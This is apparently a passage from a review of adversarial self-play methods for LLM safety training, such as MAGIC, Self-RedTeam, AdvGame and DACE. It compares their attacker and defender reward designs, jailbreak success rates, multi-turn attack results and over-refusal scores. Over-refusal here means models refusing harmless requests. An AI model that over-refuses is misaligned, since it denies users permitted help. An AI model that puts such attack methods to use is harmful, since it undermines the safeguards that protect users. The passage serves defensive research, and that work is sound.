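The full game lets through more harmful prompts than its simpler versions, but refuses fewer harmless ones. Counting both kinds of error equally, it makes fewer errors than the fixed-attacker version when less than 42% of the disguised prompts are harmful. On the same prompts, Self-RedTeam let through 44.2% of the harmful ones and answered 98.0% of the harmless ones.

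Results from different papers are hard to compare because the requests, judges and attack settings vary. PAIR succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-7B 30.5% of the time in tests by Liu and colleagues, 44.4% in tests by Wen and colleagues, and 80.4% in tests by Wang and colleagues.

### Whether the attacker's best response is the worst case

A zero-sum game gives the defender the right objective if some best response of the attacker is also the defender's worst case. MAGIC nearly meets this condition. Its attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward, plus 0.5 if the prompt is in the required format or minus 0.5 if it is not. Breaking the format lowers the attacker's reward by 1, while turning a refusal into a harmful answer raises it by 3. The attacker can therefore earn more by keeping the format even if its success rate falls by up to 33 percentage points, so its best response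 may not be the defender's worst case. This effect is probably small because a capable attacker can usually keep the format without weakening the attack.

Self-RedTeam adds a reward for preserving the seed's label. Liu and colleagues interpret this reward and the format rewards as soft versions of hard rules on what each player may do. If the attacker obeys the rules, its best response is the worst-case prompt among those allowed, just as it is inside a norm ball. The defender's format reward is different because a confusing prompt might make the defender break the format, and the defender would then lose reward without the attacker gaining any. This term stops mattering once the defender always follows the format.

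In AdvGame, the mismatch is in the main reward. The swapped rewards would be opposite if every reply lay on one scale from full deflection to full compliance, but they aren't opposite for replies that are neither, such as gibberish. The attacker's penalty for unusual text can also rule out the most damaging prompt. These problems matter little to an operator who mainly fears harmful answers, but one who fears that attackers will disrupt the service gets less protection.

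By this standard, the complementary rewards of Wang and colleagues match perfectly. But the defender's payoff they match leaves out over-refusal, so the worst case under these rewards covers only part of what the operator cares about.

### Later designs from 2026

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats over-refusal as something the attacker cannot influence. Its attacker works only on harmful requests. If the judge scores an attack as A, between 0 and 1, the defender receives 1 − A. The defender also earns a reward for helpful answers to harmless requests from a fixed dataset. Like the term R(θ), that reward depends only on the defender's model, so it does not change which attack is worst for the defender. The attacker's extra reward for coherent prompts that keep to the goal can still make a different attack the most rewarding one for the attacker.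 The design also leaves out attackers who reword harmless requests to provoke refusals.

With a 14-billion-parameter attacker, Bullwinkel and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B defender gave harmful replies to 4.7% of HarmBench prompts, the same as AdvGame, and to 21.2% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 8.5% for AdvGame. On XSTest, which measures how often a model answers harmless requests, their defender scored 2.0 percentage points below the original model (93.6%, down from 95.6%), and AdvGame scored 1.2 points below it (81.2%, down from 82.4%). The two defenders' scores are not directly comparable because Bullwinkel and colleagues took the AdvGame figure from Paulus and colleagues, whose tests gave the original model a much lower score than their own did.

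Their attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches, which may explain why the defender remained weak against unfamiliar attacks. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *DACE*, a successor to MAGIC. They sort attacks into 120 types and give the attacker up to 1 extra point for succeeding with a neglected type, or up to half a point for trying one and failing. They note that these extra points make the game general-sum.

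The new term deliberately breaks the match. With the weights from MAGIC, an attack with success probability p has an average reward of 3p − 1.5 if its type is overused and 3.5p − 1 if its type is the most neglected. The attacker would therefore choose the most neglected type with a 40% success rate (average reward 0.4) over an overused type with a 60% success rate (average reward 0.3). The defender faces a weaker attack in that step but trains against a wider range of attacks.

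Yu and colleagues also show why a trained attacker's failure is weak evidence that the game has reached a safe equilibrium. After 300 training steps, MAGIC's attacker succeeded against its own defender only 3.8% of the time. Against four models it had not trained with, it averaged 14.3%, compared with 33.5% for an untrained attacker, so it had become worse during training. MAGIC's standard training stops at step 200, however, before the end of this decline. The DACE attacker succeeded against the same MAGIC defender 16.3% of the time.

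On each of three models, the DACE defender resisted all six automated attacks tested better than MAGIC did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of the strongest attack fell from 54.7% to 42.8%. DACE trains only on single exchanges, and attacks spread over several messages still obtained a harmful answer for 79.1% of the requests tested, compared with 85.4% for MAGIC and 94.9% for the original model.
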